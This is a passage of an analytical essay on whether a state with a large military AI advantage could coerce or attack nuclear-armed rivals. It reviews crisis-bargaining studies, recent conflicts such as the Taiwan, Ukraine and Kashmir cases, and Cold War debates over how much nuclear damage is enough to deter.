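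*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, sets two conditions for using conventional force to make a nuclear rival back down. First, the stronger state must be able to win a limited fight without crossing thresholds that would make nuclear war likely. The thresholds concern where it fights, what it attacks, how large a force it uses and how long the fighting lasts. Second, it must have a strong retaliatory force of its own, so that the loser can't expect to reverse a local defeat by using a few nuclear weapons.

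The United States or China would probably meet the second condition already, and AI might help with the first. Faster planning could shorten an operation, and more precise weapons could avoid hitting the submarine bases and mobile missiles that the rival's deterrent depends on. But according to the article, such opportunities would probably be rare, because the restraint that keeps a war limited also makes it harder to win. The weaker state can also deliberately lower its nuclear threshold. Pakistan, for example, has built short-range nuclear missiles that it could fire at an invading Indian army.

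### Proxy wars, hidden attacks and faster growth

In a proxy war, a nuclear power fights its rival indirectly, through another country. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win many more of these wars. They think it might also start more of them, without much increase in the risk of all-out nuclear war.

The claim that the leader would win proxy wars is too strong. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, both to much weaker forces that the other superpower helped arm. An AI leader would probably find it easier to stop a rival from winning a proxy war than to win one itself and then control the country.

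The leader could also attack in ways that are hard to trace. AI-run cyberattacks could slow a rival's shipyards and laboratories for years without giving the rival a clear reason to threaten nuclear retaliation. However, a government that doesn't know who is attacking it can't know what to concede, so the leader would have to reveal itself to make a demand.

Larger cyberattacks may not be "subnuclear". One that wrecked a country's infrastructure could cut off water, power and hospital care for millions of people. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official policy statement, listed attacks on civilian infrastructure among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

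A slower method is to outgrow the rival economically. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so that a country's economic power would depend on how good its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and AI lets one grow by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. The first would be more than four times as large as the second after ten years and about 15 times as large after 18.

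But the United States already has a 15-fold economic lead over Russia, and that has not been enough to dictate to Moscow. Growth would matter more for the armed forces it could buy. A rival would have to either spend a ruinous share of its income to keep up or fall behind. The Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then broke up in 1991, with thousands of nuclear weapons still in working order. Historians disagree about how much the cost of the arms race contributed. The Soviet case shows that a nuclear arsenal can't save a state from political collapse, but it is weaker evidence that a rival could cause such a collapse on purpose.

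### Pressure over Taiwan

Suppose the United States had a large AI advantage and wanted to end any prospect of China taking Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory and has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. The table puts some possible American steps in order. The last column is a judgement that others could reasonably dispute.

| American step | China's position | How believable a Chinese nuclear threat would be |
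|---|---|---|
| Sell Taiwan huge numbers of autonomous drones and sea mines | An invasion becomes harder, but nobody has attacked China | Hardly at all |
| Slow Chinese shipyards with untraceable cyberattacks | China suspects the United States but can't prove it | Hardly at all |
| Station large American forces on Taiwan | China can still try sanctions or a blockade | Slightly |
| Support a formal declaration of independence | The loss looks permanent, and the Communist Party has staked its authority on unification | Somewhat |
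| Sink a Chinese invasion fleet | China has lost a war, but the mainland is untouched | Somewhat |
| Bomb missile bases and command posts on the mainland | China can't tell whether its nuclear forces are the target | Very |
| Try to overthrow the government | Its leaders have little left to lose | Very |

The threat becomes believable somewhere between the declaration of independence and the bombing of the mainland. The bombing is especially dangerous because some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an attack on conventional missiles could also destroy nuclear ones. *Threading the Needle* recommends that American planners use peacetime to prepare operations that stay within geographic limits or avoid striking such missiles. A large AI advantage could make this easier if it let the United States win at sea without striking the mainland.

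China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first implies that no conventional attack would justify a nuclear response. Relying on that pledge would be reckless once the Chinese government's survival was at stake.

If China had the AI lead instead, an American nuclear threat over Taiwan might become believable only after China had struck the United States itself or the satellites that warn it of a nuclear attack, because Taiwan is not American territory. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, warned in 2021 that China could seize Taiwan quickly and leave the island's allies to conclude that reversing this would be too difficult, costly and risky. The same AI lead would therefore gain more for China in this dispute than for the United States.

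### Studies of past nuclear crises

Political scientists have tried to measure whether the stronger side wins disputes involving nuclear powers. Their best-known studies compare nuclear arsenals, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of a military AI advantage.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that the side with more nuclear weapons wins crises more often. He divided 20 crises between nuclear-armed states into pairs of opponents and recorded the result separately for each side, which gave him 52 observations. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals 53 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for the state with the smaller one. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises, and at least one inferior state did in four. Kroenig argues that this is because a state with more weapons expects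 to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a higher risk of one.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied compellent threats, in which one state demands that another give something up or change its behaviour and threatens force if it refuses. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states. Their 2017 chapter, *Standoffs*, uses 210 such threats from 1918 to 2001, involving 242 pairs of states, and finds that even nuclear superiority over the target made no difference to success.

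They argue that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory intact, and that a state making a demand rarely has enough at stake to justify using them. In 1979, for example, China's nuclear weapons did not help it force Vietnam to withdraw from Cambodia.

The two sides disagree partly because they chose different cases. Kroenig used a well-established database of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann say about 85 per cent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages from rebels whom the Soviet Union supported. Kroenig counts this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington demanded nothing from Moscow. Kroenig replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, that it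 is often unclear whether a state is defending the status quo or trying to change it, as in the Cuban missile crisis. He therefore prefers to include every serious confrontation between nuclear powers.

They also define success differently. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it achieves its basic goals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target gives in without a large-scale fight. The American-led ultimatum to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War failed by Sechser and Fuhrmann's definition, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to drive it out.

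This difference matters a great deal for a state with an AI advantage. If it seized an island after its rival had rejected an ultimatum, Sechser and Fuhrmann would record a failed threat, even though the leader would have the island. Their result is evidence against a state getting its way by threats alone, but it provides little evidence about gains that a state takes by force and dares its rival to reverse.

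In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) also object to how Kroenig counts allies. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than Britain or France but fewer than the United States. They argue that Kroenig's method turns one Soviet success against a stronger alliance into several wins for the superior side, and say the effect of superiority disappears when they count allies' weapons together. Kroenig replies that allies don't always act together, since the United States opposed Britain and France over Suez in 1956. He says his result survives if he leaves out states with a nuclear-armed protector.

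In the draft paper *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) re-examined Kroenig's data and found his result fragile. His original figures implied only a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing so strong a link if superiority made no difference. After they fixed a coding error and used a better method for small samples, that chance rose to 7.2 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit. When they dropped Britain and France, the link was no longer statistically significant, which contradicts Kroenig's reply.

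They also questioned how Kroenig had scored individual crises. In 1995, for instance, China held military exercises near Taiwan and the United States sent naval forces. He scored this as an American victory, but they would call it a draw because China achieved some of its aims. A retaliatory force that could survive an attack was more consistently linked to success than a larger arsenal, though they warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

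Newer work looks at which disputes become crises. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser distinguish crises that both sides could have avoided from threats that surprise the target. A state that expects to lose will usually avoid a crisis if it can, so the states that do enter avoidable crises are well matched, and the stronger one has no obvious edge. A target taken by surprise has no chance to avoid the crisis, so the ability to do more damage than the other side should matter more. A 2024 draft of the study, *Compelling with the Bomb*, puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent. The distinction between avoidable crises and surprise threats might also apply to AI. A rival that had watched a lead for years would already have chosen its disputes with that lead in mind, while a secret breakthrough could catch it in a dispute it would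 otherwise have avoided.

Success rates can also mislead because they ignore the size of the demands, as a post on Duck of Minerva observes. A powerful state may be refused more often because it asks for more, while a state using salami tactics could have an excellent record of winning things that hardly matter. A reviewer of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book noted in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* that the choice to build nuclear weapons may also bias the results, since ambitious or threatened states are more likely to want them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes much of the disagreement to treating all nuclear crises as alike when they work in different ways.

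A less-noticed result from Kroenig is the most relevant to the view that an AI leader could prevail without disarming its rivals. He found that conventional military superiority helped states win crises in general but made no difference when both sides had nuclear weapons. This suggests that better drones and factories might not help much. However, Higgins and colleagues found that the side with the larger nuclear arsenal was also conventionally stronger in all but two of the pairings in Kroenig's data. With so little variation, the data can't really separate the effects of nuclear and conventional superiority.

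### North Korea, Russia, Ukraine and Kashmir

North Korea, one of Winter-Levy's examples in the 80,000 Hours interview, built its nuclear arsenal despite sanctions meant to stop it. But its artillery could already hit Seoul before it had a usable nuclear weapon, and China has helped keep North Korea's economy going. The case shows that a poor state can resist stronger states on a matter it considers vital, but not how much of that resistance depends on nuclear weapons.

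Russia's war in Ukraine gives evidence for both sides. The United States and its allies would not send troops to fight Russia, largely because of its nuclear weapons. Yet Russian nuclear warnings did not stop them from sending artillery, then tanks, then fighter aircraft. In November 2024, the American government let Ukraine fire American-made missiles into Russia. Each of these steps had once seemed too provocative. The threat of retaliation seems to have ruled out direct combat but little short of it. The war is the best recent example of gradual pressure on a major nuclear power, though that pressure did not make Russia withdraw.

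On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases that housed Russian strategic bombers, using drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. One of the bases was thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on military sites whose loss would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

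Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed part of Russia's strategic bomber force and did not suffer a nuclear attack. But Russia had been using those bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious reason to attack them. The attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, and Ukraine had no means of destroying them. If a state with a large AI advantage attacked the bombers, Russia might see it as the start of a disarming first strike.

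India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025, India blamed Pakistan and attacked what it called militant camps there on 7 May. Four days of air, missile and drone attacks followed. India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, before the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

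India has become bolder over time. In the 1999 Kargil war, it kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir. In 2016 it sent soldiers across the line, in 2019 it bombed a target in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it struck Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. This looks much like the gradual erosion that the third view predicts. Still, India sent no army into Pakistan, took no territory and won no clear political concession, and the fighting stopped within days. Nuclear threats seem to have kept the fighting small and short, although they no longer protected Pakistan's heartland from attack.

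These cases put the limit higher than many people would have guessed. Nuclear-armed states have tolerated heavy military aid to their enemies, bombing of their home territory and even the loss of some nuclear-capable aircraft. But none has faced the loss of its government or its whole retaliatory force.

### Whether the leader could know where to stop

The main objection is that nobody knows in advance where a rival's limit is. It may depend on whether the rival's leader fears a coup, feels humiliated or expects another demand, and even that leader may not know the limit until reaching it. A state could therefore succeed with 15 demands and start a nuclear war with the sixteenth.

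Uncertainty about when a weaker state would retaliate can protect it. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes this point about threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Salami tactics, in which a state advances by small steps, could defeat such threats because there is no clear line at which a country should act. But Delaney notes that Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. A weaker state can also show where its limit is by responding to early demands with small attacks.

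People who expect the leading state to prevail can reply that AI might find the limit of what a rival will accept. It could study the rival head of government's past decisions, intercepted conversations and domestic problems, then predict the response to each demand. It might also influence that response by persuading officials that war would be hopeless or that a concession would be harmless.

The reply is more convincing for ordinary diplomacy than for nuclear war. Kroenig's data contains only 20 nuclear crises in more than half a century, and none ended in nuclear war, so an AI system would have no examples of a nuclear power deciding to launch. Better intelligence about the people involved could partly make up for this. But the rival would have good reason to feed the system false signals, and even a system that was right 99 per cent of the time would leave a serious risk over a long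 series of demands. Persuasion could also fail, because the rival's leaders could use their own AI advisers to check the claims that reach them, though the advisers of a state far behind in AI might be easier to fool.

Some of this is testable. Researchers could ask AI systems to forecast how governments will respond in real disputes, record the forecasts before the outcomes are known, and check whether the systems can predict sudden escalation or only routine behaviour. Historians could use records from the 2025 fighting to check whether Indian and Pakistani leaders stopped because they feared nuclear war or because they had achieved their aims. A better database would record the size of each demand, include territory seized without a prior threat, and follow the same two states over many years. If nuclear-armed states resist harder as demands accumulate, gradual pressure has a limit even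 for a leader with far better technology. If they keep surrendering things they once called vital, their nuclear weapons protect less than the first view implies.

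## How much damage is enough to deter

A few surviving warheads can deter a state with a large AI advantage only if a small amount of damage is enough to deter it. Estimates of how much is enough range from one bomb to several hundred. In the hypothetical example of an arsenal about the size of China's, 15 warheads reached the attacker. McGeorge Bundy, the White House national security adviser for much of the 1960s, would have thought one was enough, but the Pentagon of that decade would have thought 15 far too few to deter a superpower.

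### McNamara's percentages

The best-known threshold is "assured destruction", the term used by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968. He wanted a force that could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963), a government paper on the website The President and the Bomb, defines assured destruction as the ability to kill "a sufficient fraction" of the Soviet population and destroy a sufficient fraction of Soviet industry. The definition gives no figure for either.

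McNamara's figures for how much damage would deter the Soviet Union kept changing. In December 1963 he gave President Johnson the example of 30 per cent of the Soviet population, 50 per cent of industry and 150 cities. A year later, in a secret memorandum that the National Security Archive publishes as *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (1964), he asked for 25 per cent of the population, about 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of industry. By January 1968 he was telling Congress that a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry would be enough. The Soviet Union changed leaders in 1964, but that is unlikely to explain why the population figure fell that year while the industry figure rose.

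McNamara knew the figures were uncertain, and wrote in the 1964 memorandum (National Security Archive copy) that nobody can state precisely how much destruction would guarantee deterrence. His own generals had trouble following his thinking, and in *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked an aide to collect McNamara's scattered remarks on topics such as "Level of Sufficiency" into one coherent philosophy.

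The Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office made the calculations behind the criteria. Alain Enthoven, who ran the office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published them in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), and the Office of the Historian's *102. Editorial Note* summarises the main results. The table gives their estimates for a Soviet population of 247 million. The last column, worked out from their figures, shows how many more people each additional warhead would kill.

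| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 33,000 |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 18,000 |

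The first warheads would hit the largest cities, and later ones would have to hit smaller towns or places already in ruins. Two hundred delivered warheads would meet the lower end of the 1968 criterion, and about 300 would kill a quarter of the population. Industry was more concentrated than people, so its losses would level off sooner, and doubling the force from 800 to 1,600 warheads would destroy no more of it.

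McNamara therefore set the threshold roughly where extra warheads stopped adding much damage. This was a sensible way to decide how many to buy, and it gave him an argument against the air force, which wanted thousands more missiles. But the curve describes only what American bombs would do to Soviet cities, so it can't show what Soviet leaders feared. Enthoven and Smith called the criterion a "judgment" that McNamara had reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the American public had accepted.

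The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14 per cent of its pre-war population, which is close to the first row of the table. The memory might have hardened Soviet leaders, or it might have made them dread anything similar, in which case far fewer than 100 warheads would have been enough to deter them. The losses also came over four years, after the country was invaded, and a government that can endure such losses in its own defence may not be willing to risk them by choice.

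Even the physical estimates were less certain than they look. In his 1967 *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara said 400 warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half the country's industry. In Enthoven and Smith's figures, 400 warheads would kill fewer people but destroy much more industry. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that American war planners of the period measured damage by blast and ignored fire, which could have burned down large parts of a city that the blast left standing. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979, republished by Atomic Archive) that a detailed forecast would reflect its assumptions more than the likely effects of a nuclear war.

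The old figures also need converting before anyone applies them to modern arsenals. The area a blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of the explosive yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead destroys about 0.1^(2/3), or 0.22, times the area that a one-megaton warhead does. Matching 200 one-megaton warheads would therefore take about 930 of these smaller ones, and the 15 in the earlier example would be equivalent to about three one-megaton warheads. By McNamara's standard, most of today's nuclear powers could not deter the United States even if nobody attacked their arsenals first.

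Leitenberg (2026), in a history of American counterforce, says it is relatively easy to set levels of damage that would seem prohibitive in advance. A planner counts the large cities and works out how many warheads it would take to destroy them. This calculation is probably influential partly because it is easy. It gives a definite number, although the political question of how much damage is enough to deter has no definite answer.

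### What smaller nuclear powers thought sufficient

Britain could not meet McNamara's percentages, so it adopted what officials called the Moscow criterion, the ability to destroy the Soviet capital. Moscow was the centre of an extremely centralised state, but it was also the only Soviet city with a missile defence. To keep meeting the criterion, Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that gave its submarine missiles decoys and hardened warheads.

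In 1978 British officials had to decide what a replacement force should be able to do. The Duff-Mason study, which took its name from the diplomat Antony Duff and the defence scientist Ronald Mason, offered several definitions of unacceptable damage:

- disrupting the Soviet government, including its bunkers in and around Moscow;
- "breakdown" in Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities, meaning damage so severe that a city stops functioning;
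- breakdown in Leningrad and about nine other cities, leaving Moscow out;
- grave damage, short of breakdown, to 30 targets outside Moscow.

If Britain had not targeted Moscow, it would not have needed to overcome the city's missile defence. David Owen, the foreign secretary, thought even these options demanded too much and argued that a million Soviet deaths would be enough to deter. Fourteen years earlier, McNamara had put the figure for the same adversary at 55 million.

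Some of the gap makes sense if the threshold depends on what the attacker stands to gain, as French strategists argued. General Pierre Gallois, who helped design French nuclear policy, called his version proportional deterrence. He argued that France needed to threaten only enough damage to outweigh what the Soviet Union would gain by conquering it. The Soviet Union had more to gain from defeating the United States, which was also a more dangerous enemy, so the United States would need to threaten more damage.

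Gallois's rule is the most useful of the Cold War standards for thinking about AI, because the damage it requires for deterrence rises with what the attacker expects to gain. A force large enough to deter an invader who wants France might be too small to deter one who expects to become the world's dominant power.

China relied on an even smaller threat than France did. For decades it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and they were at known sites and took hours to prepare for launch. Its leaders appear to have believed that a few warheads reaching the United States, or even the fear that a few might, would restrain Washington. Twenty large warheads could have killed many millions of Americans but almost certainly not a fifth of the population.

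China's current nuclear buildup could mean that its leaders no longer believe this. It could also mean that China may need a larger stockpile to land the same 20 warheads, because American sensors, missile defences and precise conventional weapons have improved. The size of the buildup therefore doesn't show how many warheads China's leaders think must arrive.

### Bundy's single bomb

Bundy gave the lowest estimate in "To Cap the Volcano", a *Foreign Affairs* article of October 1969. He wrote that real political leaders, American or Soviet, would recognise in advance that a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb onto one of their own cities would be "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". He thought analysts who set acceptable damage in the tens of millions of lives were in an unreal world.

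Bundy and McNamara had both advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power*, McNamara privately decided during the crisis that one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable. A year later, he was telling Johnson that the United States had to be able to destroy 150 Soviet cities. He was probably being cautious, since underestimating the damage needed to deter an enemy risks a war, while overestimating it only wastes money. He might instead have thought Soviet leaders were much harder to frighten than he was.

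Many people who quote Bundy's claim miss that it applies to decisions that would lead to a nuclear attack, not to decisions that only risk one. In 1962 he and his colleagues supported a naval blockade that they knew could lead to nuclear war, so they were willing to run some risk of a loss they would never have chosen.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy takes a position close to Bundy's, saying that one escaped submarine would probably "deprive you of any meaningful notion of victory". If he is right, a state with an AI advantage would gain very little from a strike that destroyed almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons. If the threshold is nearer McNamara's figures, the same strike might look like a success.

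### Kahn's table and the case for limiting damage

The opposing tradition begins with Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he complained that people treated nuclear war as a single outcome, the end of everything, when it could end in many different ways. He set out what he called tragic but distinguishable postwar states, for a United States of about 180 million people:

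| Americans dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn also asked people how many deaths the United States should accept to honour its promise to defend Europe. After about 15 minutes of discussion, he reported, Americans usually gave a figure between 10 and 60 million, mostly towards the upper end. Europeans guessed that Americans would accept between 2 and 20 million. This was an informal survey by a man with strong opinions, and people answering a hypothetical question may accept more deaths than a president with an hour to decide. It is still a reason to be cautious about Bundy's threshold, because intelligent people, talking calmly, named figures tens of millions of deaths higher.

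American military leaders thought in similar terms. In a memorandum to McNamara, which Lemnitzer (1961) signed as their chairman, the Joint Chiefs wanted the United States to survive a nuclear war as a free nation and come out of the first exchange with enough power left "to impose our will upon the enemy". A force that could only punish the enemy would not be enough, because they wanted to win.

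In the 1970s, American officials increasingly wanted a nuclear policy that offered more than punishment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), which favours a larger American arsenal, says they were unhappy because a policy that mainly threatened Soviet population and industry lacked flexible options. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, wanted the president to be able to order or endure smaller nuclear attacks. He told senators that an attack on military targets might cause hundreds of thousands of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out exchange (Drell and von Hippel, 1976).

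The senators were sceptical, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked how the Pentagon had arrived at the figure. Schlesinger returned with computer calculations that put deaths from a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American missile silos at about 800,000, if Americans had extensive shelters and used them. The Office of Technology Assessment later reported estimates of 2 to 20 million deaths for an attack on the silos. Schlesinger's distinction between a limited attack and an all-out one was sound, but his lower number depended on favourable conditions and on people using the shelters. A leader who relied on it when choosing an attack could have underestimated the deaths by a factor of 25.

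Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued in "Victory Is Possible", a 1980 article in *Foreign Policy*, that accurate missiles, civil defence and missile defence together could hold American deaths to about 20 million, a level they considered compatible with survival and recovery. Their critics found this grotesque and replied that a government that had lost 20 million citizens would hardly feel that it had won. They also argued that the difference between 20 million and 100 million deaths would not affect the decision, because no sane leader would choose either.

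The damage-limitation school makes a good case that losing 20 cities is meaningfully worse than losing two. Losing two would be the worst day in American history, but the other cities could send food, doctors and money. If 20 were gone, there might be nobody left to send help, and tens of millions more people would die. Since a war could begin by accident or by enemy attack, a government that can reduce the deaths has some duty to try.

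That argument justifies damage limitation as insurance, but it doesn't show that having the insurance would lead a government to start a war. Suppose a state's leaders would accept losing at most five cities for some prize. Cutting the expected loss from 20 cities to two would change their decision. If they wouldn't accept losing even one, the same improvement would change nothing. Bundy and Kahn could therefore agree about how much harm a given number of bombs would do and still disagree about whether a better defence makes war more likely.

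McNamara came to reject damage limitation for a more practical reason. The Office of the Historian recounts that he argued against a missile defence for American cities and wanted to rely on deterrence. His analysts had calculated that deaths in a nuclear exchange would be very high whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about 52. That finding depended on the technology of the time and its cost, so an advocate of AI-designed defences could accept it and still expect new defences to save more lives.

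Kahn's recovery times are the weakest part of his case. He assumed that recovery would take longer as deaths rose but would eventually come. *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggests that an economy might instead fall below the point where it can feed its survivors, and that this failure could kill as many Soviet citizens as the attack. The study found that a large attack would remove the Soviet Union from a position of power for the rest of the century. If a point of collapse exists, there may be a number of warheads beyond which a country can't recover, and nobody can say beforehand what that number is.

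### Why nobody can measure a threshold

When deterrence succeeds, it leaves almost no evidence of how much damage was needed. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States, but we would expect the same whether deterring it took the threat of 300 warheads or one, or if it never wanted to attack at all. To find a government's threshold, someone would have to gradually raise the damage it expected until it gave up a planned attack, which doesn't happen in real history.

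The closest thing to a test may be the Berlin crisis of 1961. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and had learned that the Soviet missile force was much smaller than it had feared. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a small surprise attack on the Soviet bombers and missiles. The plan had a fair chance of working but might have left millions of Americans dead. Kennedy didn't order the attack. His decision is consistent with a low threshold for deterrence, but he was also able to accept the Berlin Wall, and he might have decided differently if Soviet troops had marched into West Berlin.

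How much damage is enough to deter a state depends on the stakes and, just as much, on what it expects to happen if it doesn't attack. In 1941, Japan's leaders went to war with a country whose industry was many times larger than theirs, though several of them expected to lose a long war. An American oil embargo was draining their fuel reserves, and the United States would lift it only if Japan withdrew from China. They chose a probable disaster over what they regarded as certain decline. A 1935 estimate of how much damage would deter them would have been badly wrong by 1941.

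Leaders also differ in how much damage it takes to deter them. In Moscow in 1957, Mao Zedong told other communist leaders that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity but that the other half would survive and become socialist. He may have been bluffing to make up for having no bomb, and he was more careful in practice than he sounded, but a rival could not be certain of that. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, observes that many newer nuclear powers have personalist regimes, in which institutions and public opinion do little to check the leader's biases. The biases she discusses include overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take and what it will cost. An attacker prone to either would underestimate the retaliation it would face.

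Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, questions whether destroying cities influences governments at all, arguing that attacks on cities have had little effect on how wars turned out (Wilson 2008). American bombers burned more than 60 Japanese cities in 1945, most of them before Hiroshima, and the government fought on. This counts against the idea that any leader would surrender after one explosion. But the governments in those wars were already fighting for their survival, and a leader at peace has more to lose. We can learn little from the bombing of Japan about whether it would have attacked Pearl Harbor if it had known that its cities would burn. All of these standards also assume that leaders most want to protect people and factories.

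### How people respond to very large numbers of deaths

Even a leader who knew exactly how many people would die might not feel the difference between one death toll and another. The Nobel-winning biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi said that he would risk his life for one suffering man but could not multiply that man's suffering by a hundred million. Slovic and Lin (2020), a psychologist and a security scholar, use his remark to introduce psychic numbing, the loss of feeling as the number of victims grows.

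*Valuing life* connects this to prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains and losses. A life seems extremely valuable when it is the only one in danger, and less valuable when it is one of thousands. Past some point, concern can even fall as the numbers rise. As an illustration, if felt harm grew with the square root of the number of cities lost, losing 20 cities would feel about 4.5 times as bad as losing one. Cutting the loss from 20 cities to two would remove 90 per cent of the real harm but only about two-thirds of the felt harm.

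Numbing of this kind makes the loss of the first city count for a great deal, which supports Bundy and the case for small arsenals. But it also means that once a leader has accepted the loss of a few cities, threatening more will do little to change his mind. A weaker state therefore can't rely on building more weapons to restore deterrence against such a leader.

There is experimental evidence for the numbing, though it concerns a different choice. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. They could let the war continue, which would kill a number of American soldiers that varied between groups, or end it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Some groups read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read 2 million.

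The larger bomb drew significant support even when continuing the war would lead to only 100 American deaths, and people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as that number rose. One comparison tested the theory directly. For some groups, the bomb would reduce American deaths from 8,000 to none, and for others from 20,000 to 12,000. It would save 8,000 soldiers in both cases, but support was lower in the second, where 12,000 others would still die.

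In a later question, the researchers showed participants both bombs side by side. They had predicted that more people would support the bomb that would kill 100,000 when they could compare it with the one that would kill 2 million, and they conclude that such comparisons can make a nuclear strike seem a "lesser evil". A government considering a disarming strike might see a similar comparison. A briefing that compared losing two American cities by attacking now with losing 50 in a later war could make the attack look like the better choice, even if nobody had shown that the later war would happen.

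The experiment is limited evidence about damage thresholds because the participants were members of the public taking an online survey, the civilians were foreign, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Someone who would kill 2 million foreign civilians may still be unwilling to lose one city at home. In a 2025 *New Yorker* article that Bunk excerpts, Lin complained that people discuss nuclear options in which "only two million people die". Planners have talked this way about losses on their own side much less often, though Kahn and Gray both did.

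AI might make these habits worse. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could amplify human cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information during a crisis. A leader relying on such a system might be less moved by a very precise forecast of deaths than Kennedy was by a rough one.

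### How a very large prize changes the threshold

A state's threshold is roughly how much better off it would be after a successful attack than if it didn't attack, ignoring retaliation. In the earlier example, all-out war did 1,000 units of harm, and an island was worth 10 units to the stronger state. Suppose that losing a city does 50 units of harm. The values in this table are invented, but they show how the threshold changes.

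| What the attacker believes | Value of success | Value of not attacking | Threshold in units | Threshold in cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could gain a disputed island | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| It could gain lasting dominance, and otherwise nothing changes | 300 | 0 | 300 | 6 |
| It could gain lasting dominance, but will get much of it peacefully anyway | 300 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| It could gain lasting dominance, and otherwise a rival will | 300 | −400 | 700 | 14 |

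A prize as large as lasting dominance can therefore make a government accept losses that it would never consider over Taiwan or Berlin. Fifteen arriving warheads would still deter the attacker in every row, but only barely in the last. If its missile defence intercepted two more warheads in that case, the attack would look worthwhile. The claim that one bomb has always been enough is based on disputes in which the prize was fairly small.

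A state with a large and secure AI advantage would be the best able to attack but may have the least reason to, because it could expect to keep gaining without a nuclear war, as the third view predicts. Its position would resemble the third row. The fourth row fits a state that is losing the race, or one that leads but expects to be overtaken within a year or two. A narrow lead that is about to close could therefore be more dangerous than a wide one, if it is still large enough to make an attack feasible.

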